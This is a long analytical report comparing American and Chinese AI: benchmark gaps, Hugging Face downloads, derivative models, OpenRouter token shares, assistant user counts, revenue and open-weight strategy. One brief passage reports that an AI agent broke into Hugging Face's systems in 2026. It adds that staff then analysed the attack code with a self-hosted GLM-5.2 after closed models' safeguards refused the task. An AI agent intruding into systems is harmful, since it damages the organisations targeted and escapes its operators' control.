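Such delays can also create a false trend. If American companies wait longer to release their models, Chinese models seem to catch up, then seem to fall back when the American models come out. The writer scaling01 argued that this was happening in July 2026. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had presumably finished training by then, and scaling01 predicted that they would be "entirely different beasts" and end the talk of China catching up.

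Anthropic and OpenAI released the two models in the first three days of September, and the gap widened again, as predicted. But Fable 5.1 scored only three points higher than Fable 5 on the same version of the index. So withheld models explain some of the apparent catch-up in July, though less than scaling01 expected.

Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so the distortion depends on which side waits longer. scaling01 thinks American companies do more safety testing, which could add about a month to their delays. MiniMax also shows little sign of having a much stronger model ready. Ryan Lee, its head of developer relations, told the press in December that work on M4.1 had begun, but would not promise that it would beat Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released by October.

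The distortion has probably grown since the spring, given the unreleased models that Mills describes. Epoch's table includes one unreleased American system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but has no overall score for it.

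## How much do developers build on Chinese models?

Developers now download more open-weight models from China than from the United States, and they adapt Alibaba's Qwen models more often than any others. How much they rely on Chinese models in finished products is much less certain. A download for an automated test counts the same as one for a product with a million users. Counts of derivative models and of the tokens that hosting and routing services process give a fuller picture, though each has its own gaps.

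### Four counts of downloads

Most of the data come from Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million public models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models accounted for 41% of its downloads over the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, which summarizes the same data, gives the American share as 36.5% and the period as February 2025 to February 2026.

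An earlier study found much lower shares for both countries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Among models created in the last year of that period, Chinese ones took 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported 44.2% and 27.9% from the same project. Those figures probably come from the project's public dashboard, which uses raw counts, whereas the paper counts at most one download per user per day. The Decoder's table lists 2.7 billion downloads for China, more than the 2.2 billion in the paper's whole dataset.

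*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads of about 1,500 language models since November 2023. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models had 723 million, and European models had 163 million. Because these totals include the years when Meta's Llama dominated, Chinese models must have passed American ones in monthly downloads before July 2025.

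| Count | Models and period | Chinese share | American share | China's part of the two countries' downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| The Decoder | Popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | about 56% | about 35% | 61% |

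Across studies, China's share of all downloads ranges from 17% to 56%, but its share of combined US and Chinese downloads ranges only from 52% to 61%. The apparent rise from 17.1% in one study to 41% in the next, within a few months, therefore comes mostly from differences in how the studies count downloads.

### Why the shares differ

Models without a clear country account for much of the difference. In the count by Longpre and colleagues, models uploaded by unaffiliated users received 33.8% of downloads and those from international or online groups received another 23.8%, so more than half of downloads were not assigned to any country. Many of these accounts repackage other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of all downloads. If someone downloads such an account's copy of a Qwen model, the download is counted under the account, not under China.

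In Hugging Face's figures, China and the United States together have 77.5%, leaving 22.5% for Europe and everyone else. The company must have assigned many of the community models to a country or left them out, but it does not explain which in its post. Lambert and Brand avoid the problem by tracking only organisations headquartered in the United States, China or Europe.

China's lead also depends on the time window, since it appears only among recent models. Over the whole period since 2020, Longpre and colleagues find that the United States has 27.5% of downloads and China has 6.3%, because American companies made most of the popular early models.

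Download shares depend heavily on which models are counted, even over nearly the same period. From March 2025 to March 2026, the download totals in *The ATOM Report* rose by 1.05 billion for China, 546 million for the United States and 98 million for Europe. China therefore had 62% of the new downloads and the United States 32%, compared with 41% and 36.5% in Hugging Face's count for almost the same year. *The ATOM Report* excludes image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search it. American embedding models have long been popular, so including them raises the American share. The narrower count is better for comparing large language models.

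### Qwen against Google and Meta

China leads in downloads mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026. Without Qwen, Chinese models would have had about 208 million, far fewer than American models. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are the Chinese labs closest to the American frontier in capability, but Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls adoption of their models "quite limited".

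Qwen pulled further ahead during 2026. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reports that by mid-August, Hugging Face had recorded 418 million downloads that year for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, puts Qwen's figure at about 2.045 billion, which is almost five times Google's total and nine times Meta's.

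Alibaba announced more than 3 billion downloads. Rai writes that these came in the previous six months, while CCPIT describes them as a cumulative total that includes other platforms, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. The cumulative reading fits the other data better. Lambert and Brand counted roughly 790 million Qwen downloads by the end of January, and adding Hugging Face's 2.045 billion gives about 2.8 billion, though this counts January twice. The headlines compared Alibaba's 3 billion, a total for all platforms and years, with figures for Google and Meta that cover seven and a half months on one site.

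### What a download does not show

Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. Many of these requests come from automated tests. The program vLLM, which companies use to run models, fetches a small old model called OPT-125M every time its developers test a change, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Download counts can also understate use, because a company can serve millions of customers from a model it downloaded once and copied to thousands of its own chips.

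Small models get most of the downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises a study of the site's activity that Hugging Face published in August:

- Models with fewer than a billion parameters take 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion take 1%.
- Just 1.5% of the site's repositories, the folders that hold models, account for 99.2% of downloads.
- None of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and thirteen of them date from 2022.

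The most downloaded model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model. Developers and their software downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months, three quarters as often as the entire Qwen family. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman found in July that this model accounted for 9.1% of downloads among the top 3,000 models, and the top ten accounted for 24.8%. Friedman warns against assuming that spending on computing follows the same pattern. An answer from Kimi K3 takes far more computation than a search with an embedding model.

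Comparing models within size classes removes some of this distortion. The table shows the most downloaded Chinese and American models in each class in May 2026, as listed in *The ATOM Report*.

| Parameters | Top Chinese model | Downloads | Top American model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | Gemma 3 1B | 36.5 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8 million | Llama 3.2 1B | 68.6 million |
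| 7–9 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | 133.8 million | Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.6 million | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 million |
| 50–100 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.3 million | Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | Qwen3-235B | 4.4 million | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek R1 | 24.8 million | Llama 3.1 405B | 20.6 million |

American models come first in four of the seven classes. China's overall lead depends on its strength among the smallest models and on the number of Qwen models in every class.

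Older models have had longer to collect downloads, so Lambert and Brand also compare models at the same age:

relative adoption = a model's downloads t days after release / downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

A model with a score above 1 is ahead of the tenth-placed model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Z.ai's GLM-5 reached 20 after a month but fell to 7 after three, and MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4 after a week to below 1. DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1 in the period tracked. These results weaken the idea that developers have given up on American open-weight models. OpenAI released few of them, but they were popular with people who wanted a fairly large model.

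### Derivative models

A derivative model is somewhat better evidence of use, because someone has chosen a base model and developed it further. In its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 82,506 of Google's models and, by implication, about 58,000 of Meta's. Qwen's count was over 113,000 in March and passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

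Alibaba claims that more than 300,000 models have been built on Qwen, about twice as many as Hugging Face counted in the same month. The two may define such models differently. In March, Hugging Face counted over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag, nearly twice its stricter count.

The share of new derivatives has changed faster than the totals. According to *The ATOM Report*, Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Qwen alone had 69% that month, and Llama had 11%. Lambert and Brand count only derivatives with more than five downloads and exclude copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. The second exclusion matters because there are 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to one popular format, only 54 of them made by Alibaba.

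Qwen is well suited to adapting because a hobbyist can retrain its smaller models on a single graphics card, and its usual licence allows commercial use with few conditions. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, so their low derivative counts reflect the cost of adapting a very large model as well as developers' preferences.

Most derivatives have few users. Across the site, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The number of derivatives is better evidence of what students, researchers and hobbyists experiment with than of what companies put into products.

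### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, an American service, lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one API. It counts the tokens each model processes, so it measures use directly. Using its data, Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

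The 72.7% covers only the ten most used open-weight models each month, so it excludes Claude, GPT and Gemini. Meta's share is zero because no Llama model made the top ten, but people may still have been using Llama. The shares also change quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of the tokens.

Rankings that include closed models also favour China. An article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, reported in July 2026 that the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh. But the list ranks individual models, and Anthropic had several on sale, so customers who moved to a newer Claude lowered the older one's rank without leaving the company.

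OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its users and selection of models are limited and the figures are skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. A company that uses only Claude, for example, can buy directly from Anthropic, and its tokens then don't appear in OpenRouter's statistics. Lambert and Brand reply that the available measures of use all show the same trend as downloads. They are probably right that Chinese models gained ground among open-weight models, but agreement between the measures doesn't make OpenRouter's customers representative of the whole market.

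龙 reports that open-weight models handled nearly a third of the AI requests in June 2026 on the platform of Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications. Even if all of those models were Chinese, closed models still handled more than two thirds of the requests.

Chinese models' share of tokens also overstates their share of revenue. 凤凰网 gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At those prices, Claude Fable 5 would bring in about eleven times as much revenue for the same number of output tokens.

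### Do most American start-ups use Chinese models?

The claim that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese models comes from a remark by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He told The Economist in August 2025 that there was about an 80% chance that a start-up was using a Chinese model, but he was talking about start-ups that build on open models. Later versions of the claim often left out the limit to open models. If a quarter of start-ups use open models, for example, 80% of that quarter is a fifth of all start-ups. The number was also one investor's estimate, based on the companies he meets, not a survey result.

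Global download figures don't show how much Americans use Chinese models, because they classify models by where the developer is based, not by where the user is. Hugging Face notes that people tend to use models from their own region most, so China's share of downloads among American users is probably lower than its 41% share worldwide.

There is better evidence that American companies use Chinese models for particular jobs. According to 龙, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS found in June 2026 that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. A common method is routing, in which software sends difficult tasks to an expensive model and simple ones to a cheap model, which is sometimes Chinese. A company that routes tasks to Chinese models uses them every day but can replace them fairly easily, because its software already handles several suppliers.

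American companies that publish their own models rely even more heavily on Chinese ones. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face's August analysis found that most American models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion parameters were built on Chinese models. These developers can keep using the weights they already have, but for the next generation they depend on new Chinese models or better American ones.

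Developers sometimes choose Chinese models for reasons other than price. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the task. Its staff finished the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 running on the company's own servers.

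## How many people use each country's AI assistants, and who earns money from them?

Most people who use AI do so through an assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or ByteDance's Doubao (the most popular in China), and never download a model. American assistants have more users worldwide than Chinese ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic have far more revenue than any Chinese AI start-up.

### Counting users

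An active user is someone who opens an assistant at least once in a given period. A person who opens ChatGPT once in November counts towards the monthly total but only one weekly total, so an assistant's monthly count is at least as large as its weekly count, and often much larger.

Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users on 2 November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), which reports a gain of 200 million in two months. The Chinese figures in the table are monthly estimates by the analytics firm Xsignal, taken from 杜 and 罗's *AI App月报* (2026) and *AI App半年考* (2026), both published in the same Beijing newspaper.

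| Assistant | Active users | Period | Date | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly | November 2026 | OpenAI |
| Meta AI | about 1 billion | Monthly | May 2025 | Meta |
| Gemini app | over 750 million | Monthly | End of 2025 | Google |
| Claude | 18.9 million | Monthly | 2025 or earlier | Anthropic |
| Doubao | 529 million | Monthly | July 2026 | Xsignal |
| Qwen | 177 million | Monthly | July 2026 | Xsignal |
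| DeepSeek | 139 million | Monthly | July 2026 | Xsignal |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | under 100 million | Monthly | June 2026 | Xsignal |
| Kimi | 42 million | Monthly | July 2026 | Xsignal |

The figures for Meta AI, Gemini and Claude are too old to rank the American assistants today. Meta's figure also includes people who use the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. ChatGPT clearly has more users than Doubao, because its monthly total must be at least its weekly total of 1.2 billion, but the two counts don't show how many times more.

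Estimates of the Chinese apps' user numbers differ too. QuestMobile, another analytics firm, put Doubao at 382 million monthly users, Qwen at 167 million and DeepSeek at 130 million in the first half of 2026, according to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026). Xsignal's June figures for the three were 24% to 38% higher, partly because Xsignal also counts visitors to Doubao's website, while QuestMobile's ranking covers only apps.

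Monthly totals can also rise and fall quickly. Qwen went from 72 million users in January to 322 million in February, when Chinese companies gave away cash over the Lunar New Year to attract users. It then fell below 200 million. Kimi grew by 62% in July after Moonshot released K3, while DeepSeek lost 16% of its users. Doubao's separate study app lost 40% that month, so school holidays may explain some of July's declines.

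Frequency of use is a better sign of habit. 李 (2026), in *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一*, gives QuestMobile's figures for September:

| Assistant | Uses per user in the month | Minutes per user in the month |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 72.0 | 132.5 |
| DeepSeek | 65.9 | 136.7 |
| Yuanbao | 38.7 | – |
| Kimi | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen | under 20 | – |

The average Doubao user opened the app more than twice a day, for just under two minutes each time. Qwen leads the world in downloads by developers, but users of its app opened it less than once a day. Kimi's low figure also shows that a lab can be near the technical frontier without having the most-used assistant.

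### How many people in China use generative AI?

More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body (Xinhua, *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million*, 2026). Asking questions was the most common use, reported by 76% of users. The 700 million figure is an estimate, according to 王's Chinese-language article *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026).

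Commercial counts of monthly app users are lower. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 앱 시장, 월간 사용자 5.77억명…동반·교육형 AI가 뜬다*, reports 577 million from the data company Analysys. QuestMobile counted 499 million users of "AI-native" apps, meaning apps built around AI from the start. 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*, dates that figure to June, while TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) dates it to May.

QuestMobile counted 755 million users of the AI apps that phone makers supply with their phones. That is more than CNNIC's total for all generative AI, so CNNIC evidently doesn't count everyone who uses a phone's assistant. The totals differ more because of what they count than because of the month they cover. Even the lowest, 499 million, is well above the population of the United States.

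Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 16.3% of working-age people in China used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States. The American share had risen to 33.0% by the second quarter of 2026, ranking 21st in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

The Chinese estimate is almost certainly much too low. It was still 16.4% in early 2026, according to Arab News' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. China has roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64, so that share would be about 160 million people, less than half the number who use Doubao's app alone.

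Microsoft's estimate for China is too low because of how it was made. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) bases its estimates on usage data from the company's own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Arab News adds that the data come mainly from Windows computers and services such as Bing, and that Microsoft lacks consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran. Most Chinese users are on phones. Microsoft also sees only part of the use on Apple devices, so the American share may be too low as well.

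Because of these problems, we can't tell from CNNIC's 50% for China and Microsoft's 33% for the United States which country has the higher rate of use. China does have more domestic users, because it has four times as many people.

### Two separate home markets

American companies have almost no access to Chinese consumers. The leading ones don't offer their assistants in mainland China, Chinese internet filters block ChatGPT's website, and China has required public chatbots to register with regulators since 2023. Doubao and Qwen therefore compete for several hundred million people without facing ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew its service from China in July 2024, with a negligible effect on ChatGPT's worldwide growth, according to *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND.

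The American market is more open than the Chinese one. Americans can visit the websites of Chinese assistants, but few do. Wang and Siler-Evans find that Chinese services received 0.4% of American visits to AI assistant websites in 2024 and 4.4% in 2025.

Before the release of DeepSeek R1, Chinese assistants had a meaningful share of visits only in mainland China and Hong Kong. MiniMax was an early exception among Chinese companies, earning more than 70% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China.

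### Where Chinese assistants have won users abroad

Wang and Siler-Evans used traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb to track visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese services between April 2024 and August 2025. Combined monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion to 8.2 billion.

Visits to Chinese AI services rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. Their share of world traffic went from 3% to 13%, then fell to about 6% by August as visits to them declined and visits to American services kept growing. Other Chinese assistants did not lose visitors to DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's new visits added to the Chinese total.

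Chinese services' share of visits rose most in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America. The smallest increases were mostly in Europe, Australia, and East and South Asia. The share passed 10% in 30 countries and 20% in 11. In Yemen it rose from 5.1% to 35.3%.

Website visits miss much of people's AI use, including phone apps, API requests and models that people run on their own computers. Most Chinese users prefer apps, and open-weight Chinese models are easier to run privately than closed American ones, so the 6% figure probably understates Chinese models' share of total use. App data show a similar American lead, though. By June 2025, people had installed DeepSeek's app about a tenth as often as the ChatGPT and Gemini apps combined.

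Microsoft instead estimated DeepSeek's market share by country in 2025. The last column below is that share multiplied by the proportion of working-age people who use AI, which gives a rough estimate of the proportion who use DeepSeek.

| Country | DeepSeek's share | Working-age people who use AI | Implied DeepSeek users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 56% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Cuba | 49% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
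| Russia | 43% | 8.0% | 3.4% |

DeepSeek was thus dominant or nearly dominant in some countries where few people used AI. Microsoft also estimates that DeepSeek's use in Africa is two to four times the level in other regions. The estimates for individual countries call for caution, because Microsoft gives DeepSeek 89% of the Chinese market, which is hard to reconcile with QuestMobile's data from the following year, where Doubao had almost three times as many app users as DeepSeek.

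Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's success abroad mainly to access, since the chatbot is free, requires no credit card, and works in countries where American services face restrictions. ClickOrlando (2026), a Florida news site, reports that in many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was also the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei.

Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that price explains much, because every major American assistant also has a free version. They found that Chinese models had come to support nearly as many languages as American ones, and they doubt that embassies influence ordinary users. By elimination, they suggest that Chinese models first had to become good enough, which R1 achieved.

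That explains why use rose everywhere at once but not why it rose so much more in Yemen than in Germany. Wang and Siler-Evans find that Chinese services did better in poorer countries, but the correlation with income per person is weak (r = −0.25), so income accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries. Restrictions on American services are a more convincing explanation for Russia, Belarus and Cuba. Neither study covers the period since Kimi K3 was released, so Chinese assistants may now be more widely used abroad than these figures show.

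### Revenue, listings and valuations

AI companies often report a run rate, or annualised revenue, which projects recent revenue over a full year. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion equals about $6.75 billion a month. A fast-growing company's run rate is well above what it earned in the past year, so the table separates run rates from annual accounts.

| Company | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
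| Anthropic | about $81 billion | Run rate at 31 October 2026 |
| OpenAI | about $50 billion | Annualised revenue, late November 2026 |
| Moonshot | over $100 million | Annual recurring revenue, early 2026 |
| Z.ai | 724 million yuan (about $100 million) | Revenue in 2025 |
| MiniMax | $79 million | Revenue in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | under $205 million | Theoretical maximum, early 2025 |

Anthropic reported its $81 billion run rate in a filing with the American securities regulator, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The run rate had been about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in May, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026) notes that Anthropic also warned in the filing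 that its growth may slow sharply.

OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly. 鞭牛士's *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元* (2026) put it at an annualised $40 billion by August, and The Wall Street Journal put it at roughly $50 billion in late November. The gap with Anthropic comes partly from accounting. Axios reported in October that an earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The two companies' revenues are much closer when counted this way.

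DeepSeek does not publish financial accounts. In March 2025 it calculated that its revenue for one day would have been $562,027, or $205 million over a year, if it had charged R1's full price for every token. It added that its actual revenue was much lower, because its app was free and many API customers paid less.

The Chinese figures are older than the American ones, and all these companies have probably grown since. It is fairer to compare them at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's run rate was about 50 times the combined 2025 revenue of Z.ai and MiniMax. Comparing a run rate with a full year's revenue favors Anthropic, but not by enough to explain a difference that large.

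Investors still valued the Chinese companies highly relative to their revenue, because they expected it to grow from a very small base. Z.ai and MiniMax were each worth about $6.5 billion at their listing prices in January 2026, or roughly 65 and 80 times their 2025 revenue. Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May was about 20 times its annualized revenue.

High revenue has not made OpenAI profitable. The Next Web reported that it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. MiniMax lost more relative to its revenue, with an adjusted loss of $251 million on revenue of $79 million in 2025. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. It will need much more revenue than it has now to pay for these commitments.

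### Revenue per user

OpenAI's $50 billion and 1.2 billion weekly users work out to about $42 per user a year. That figure includes sales to developers through the API, which made up about 28% of projected revenue in 2024, according to Wang and Siler-Evans. If that share still held, ChatGPT itself would bring in about $30 per weekly user.

Most of those people pay nothing. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, or about 8% of its weekly users. In February the share was between 6% and 7%, with more than 50 million personal subscribers and 9 million paying business users out of 900 million weekly users.

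Among Chinese companies, MiniMax has the best-matched revenue and user figures. In the first nine months of 2025, it had revenue of $53.4 million and an average of 27.6 million monthly users, or about $2.60 per user annualized, including API sales. OpenAI's $42 is per weekly user. Even if ChatGPT had twice as many monthly users as weekly ones, OpenAI would still earn about $21 per monthly user, eight times as much as MiniMax.

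A rougher calculation for Moonshot gives a similar result. Its $100 million in recurring revenue from early 2026, divided by Kimi's 26 million users in June, is about $4 per user. Moonshot's revenue has probably risen since it released K3.

Dividing revenue by users would be meaningless for Anthropic. Its current run rate divided by its old count of 18.9 million users is more than $4,000 per person, but that count predates most of the company's growth, and businesses using the API supplied about 85% of its revenue when Wang and Siler-Evans examined it. Anthropic leads in revenue without having the most popular consumer assistant.

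### Does China lead in use and America in revenue?

China has more AI users at home than the United States does, but ChatGPT alone has more weekly users worldwide than CNNIC counts for all generative AI in China. There is good evidence that US companies that sell AI directly earn more revenue from it than their Chinese counterparts. The common view that China is better at putting AI to use and the United States is better at making money from it is therefore only partly supported.

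AI adoption also includes its use in factories, offices and public services. Wang and Siler-Evans describe Chinese subsidies intended to make AI as easy for industry to use as water or electricity. Counts of chatbot users don't measure whether that policy is working.

Direct revenue also understates what AI may be worth to China's largest technology companies. Alibaba connects Qwen to its other services, so an order that begins in the assistant can earn money for the shopping business without appearing as AI revenue. ByteDance and Tencent can use assistants to keep people within their apps. These benefits may not cover the cost of the assistants. 杜 and 罗 report that Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in the second quarter of 2026, to 67.7 billion yuan, and Tencent's rose 176%, to 52.8 billion yuan, with most of the increases going to AI infrastructure.

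According to 杜 and 罗, Chinese companies shifted during 2026 from recruiting users to trying to get them to pay for useful work, encouraged partly by the success of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. In February, Chinese companies were giving away cash to attract users, while Anthropic's revenue from paying customers was growing rapidly.

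## Why do Chinese companies give their models away, and will they continue?

Chinese AI start-ups earn far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet most of them let anyone download their leading models for free. They are short of chips and foreign customers, and releasing the weights helps with both. The practice will probably continue while those shortages last. But some Chinese companies already keep their strongest models closed, others release the weights late, and Chinese models are no longer as reliably cheaper than American ones as they were in early 2026.

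### How a free model earns money

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still sell access to it. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access after other companies start hosting Kimi K3.

Free weights also make foreign customers more willing to try a Chinese model. A German bank may not want to send its data to China, but it can run an open-weight model on its own servers or rent it from a European host. Mistral, for example, has offered GLM-5.4 on its European servers since 2 December. And no government can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on GLM-5.2, argues that open-weight models became more attractive in June, when Washington restricted access to Claude Fable 5. Some doubts remain, because the weights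 don't reveal what data the developer used. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, tells Krywko that "we might not know what's in there."

For a young company, downloads are also publicity. Luong writes that popular open models have helped new Chinese labs attract staff, investors and customers.

Open weights put pressure on rivals' prices too. OpenAI has to recover its training costs from its customers, whereas a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model only has to cover its own servers and staff. Alibaba has a further reason to publish Qwen, because companies that build on a free Qwen model may rent servers from Alibaba's large cloud business to run it.

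### Kimi K3 and other companies' computers

When Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, it had more demand for K3 than its chips could serve. It released the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Any company with enough hardware could then serve the customers Moonshot had turned away. Chan expected large American platforms such as Databricks to do so, and said that releasing the weights unlocks computing capacity "that other people have invested in and built up".

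During a chip shortage, Moonshot loses very little when customers use Kimi through another host. It could not have served those customers anyway, and some of them will build software around Kimi and stay with it. Once Moonshot has spare chips, however, each customer who uses another host is a lost sale.

American companies were hosting Z.ai's GLM-5.4 a day after Z.ai opened its own API. ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed seven providers on 3 December, including the American companies Baseten, Crusoe, Modal and Prime Intellect. Most charged the same as Z.ai, $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, while Prime Intellect charged $1.20 and $4.00. Z.ai's own service had been available 88% of the time, compared with at least 99% for five of the other hosts. Figures from one day are weak evidence, but they fit Chan's argument that outside hosts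 make up for a Chinese lab's lack of capacity.

Companies that host an open model usually don't owe its developer anything. Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model for free. A developer can still negotiate a share of the host's revenue. *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), a brief from the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经, links to an October report that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock had added GLM-5.3 and would share revenue with Z.ai according to usage. Deals like this would let Chinese labs earn money abroad without building their own data centres or sales networks there.

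### The "two loops"

Luong adds an industrial argument, in which open models feed two loops:

- In the digital loop, a lab publishes a model, other developers adapt it, and their improvements help the next model. ByteDance, for example, built a video-captioning model on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and in late 2025 it became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face.
- In the physical loop, factories and robot makers use cheap open models, collect data from their operations, and train better models on that data.

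A camera that checks products on an assembly line needs a small model trained for that job, which can run on a modest chip. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work in AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. If they are right, American export controls, which mainly restrict the chips used for frontier training, will do little to slow China's industrial use of AI.

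The evidence is better for the digital loop than for the physical one. Luong's main factory example is a plant in Guangdong where data from high-definition cameras helped cut equipment repair rates by 20%, saving about $140,000 a year. This doesn't show that the data improved anyone's next model. A factory that runs Qwen on its own computers has no need to send its data to Alibaba. Luong also quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who in 2025 described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered".

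The physical loop therefore does more to explain why the Chinese government likes open models than why Moonshot publishes them, because cheaper factories benefit China as a whole but don't earn Moonshot any money.

### What Beijing has done

China's government has promoted open AI development since its 2017 national plan, and repeated the aim in its 2021 five-year plan and its August 2025 "AI+" initiative. Luong reports that local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in open-source AI. The state also subsidises customers who pay for access to models, partly because Chinese consumers are reluctant to pay for software. Three poorer regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, although data centres there were using only 20–30% of their capacity.

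By Luong's count of Epoch AI's data, the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American number rose from 213 to 622. The timing is consistent with the policy having contributed to China's increase, but the American total nearly tripled without such a policy. Cheap electricity helps closed models as much as open ones. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a real preference or an adaptation to scarce chips. Chan thinks the chip shortage makes open weights more attractive but doesn't fully explain why Chinese companies release them.

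### A partial retreat

Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has kept some of its largest closed, including Qwen 3.6 Max. OpenAI and Google also give away smaller models and charge for their flagships. This approach suits a company that has its own cloud and plenty of customers, because it depends less on other people's computers than Moonshot does.

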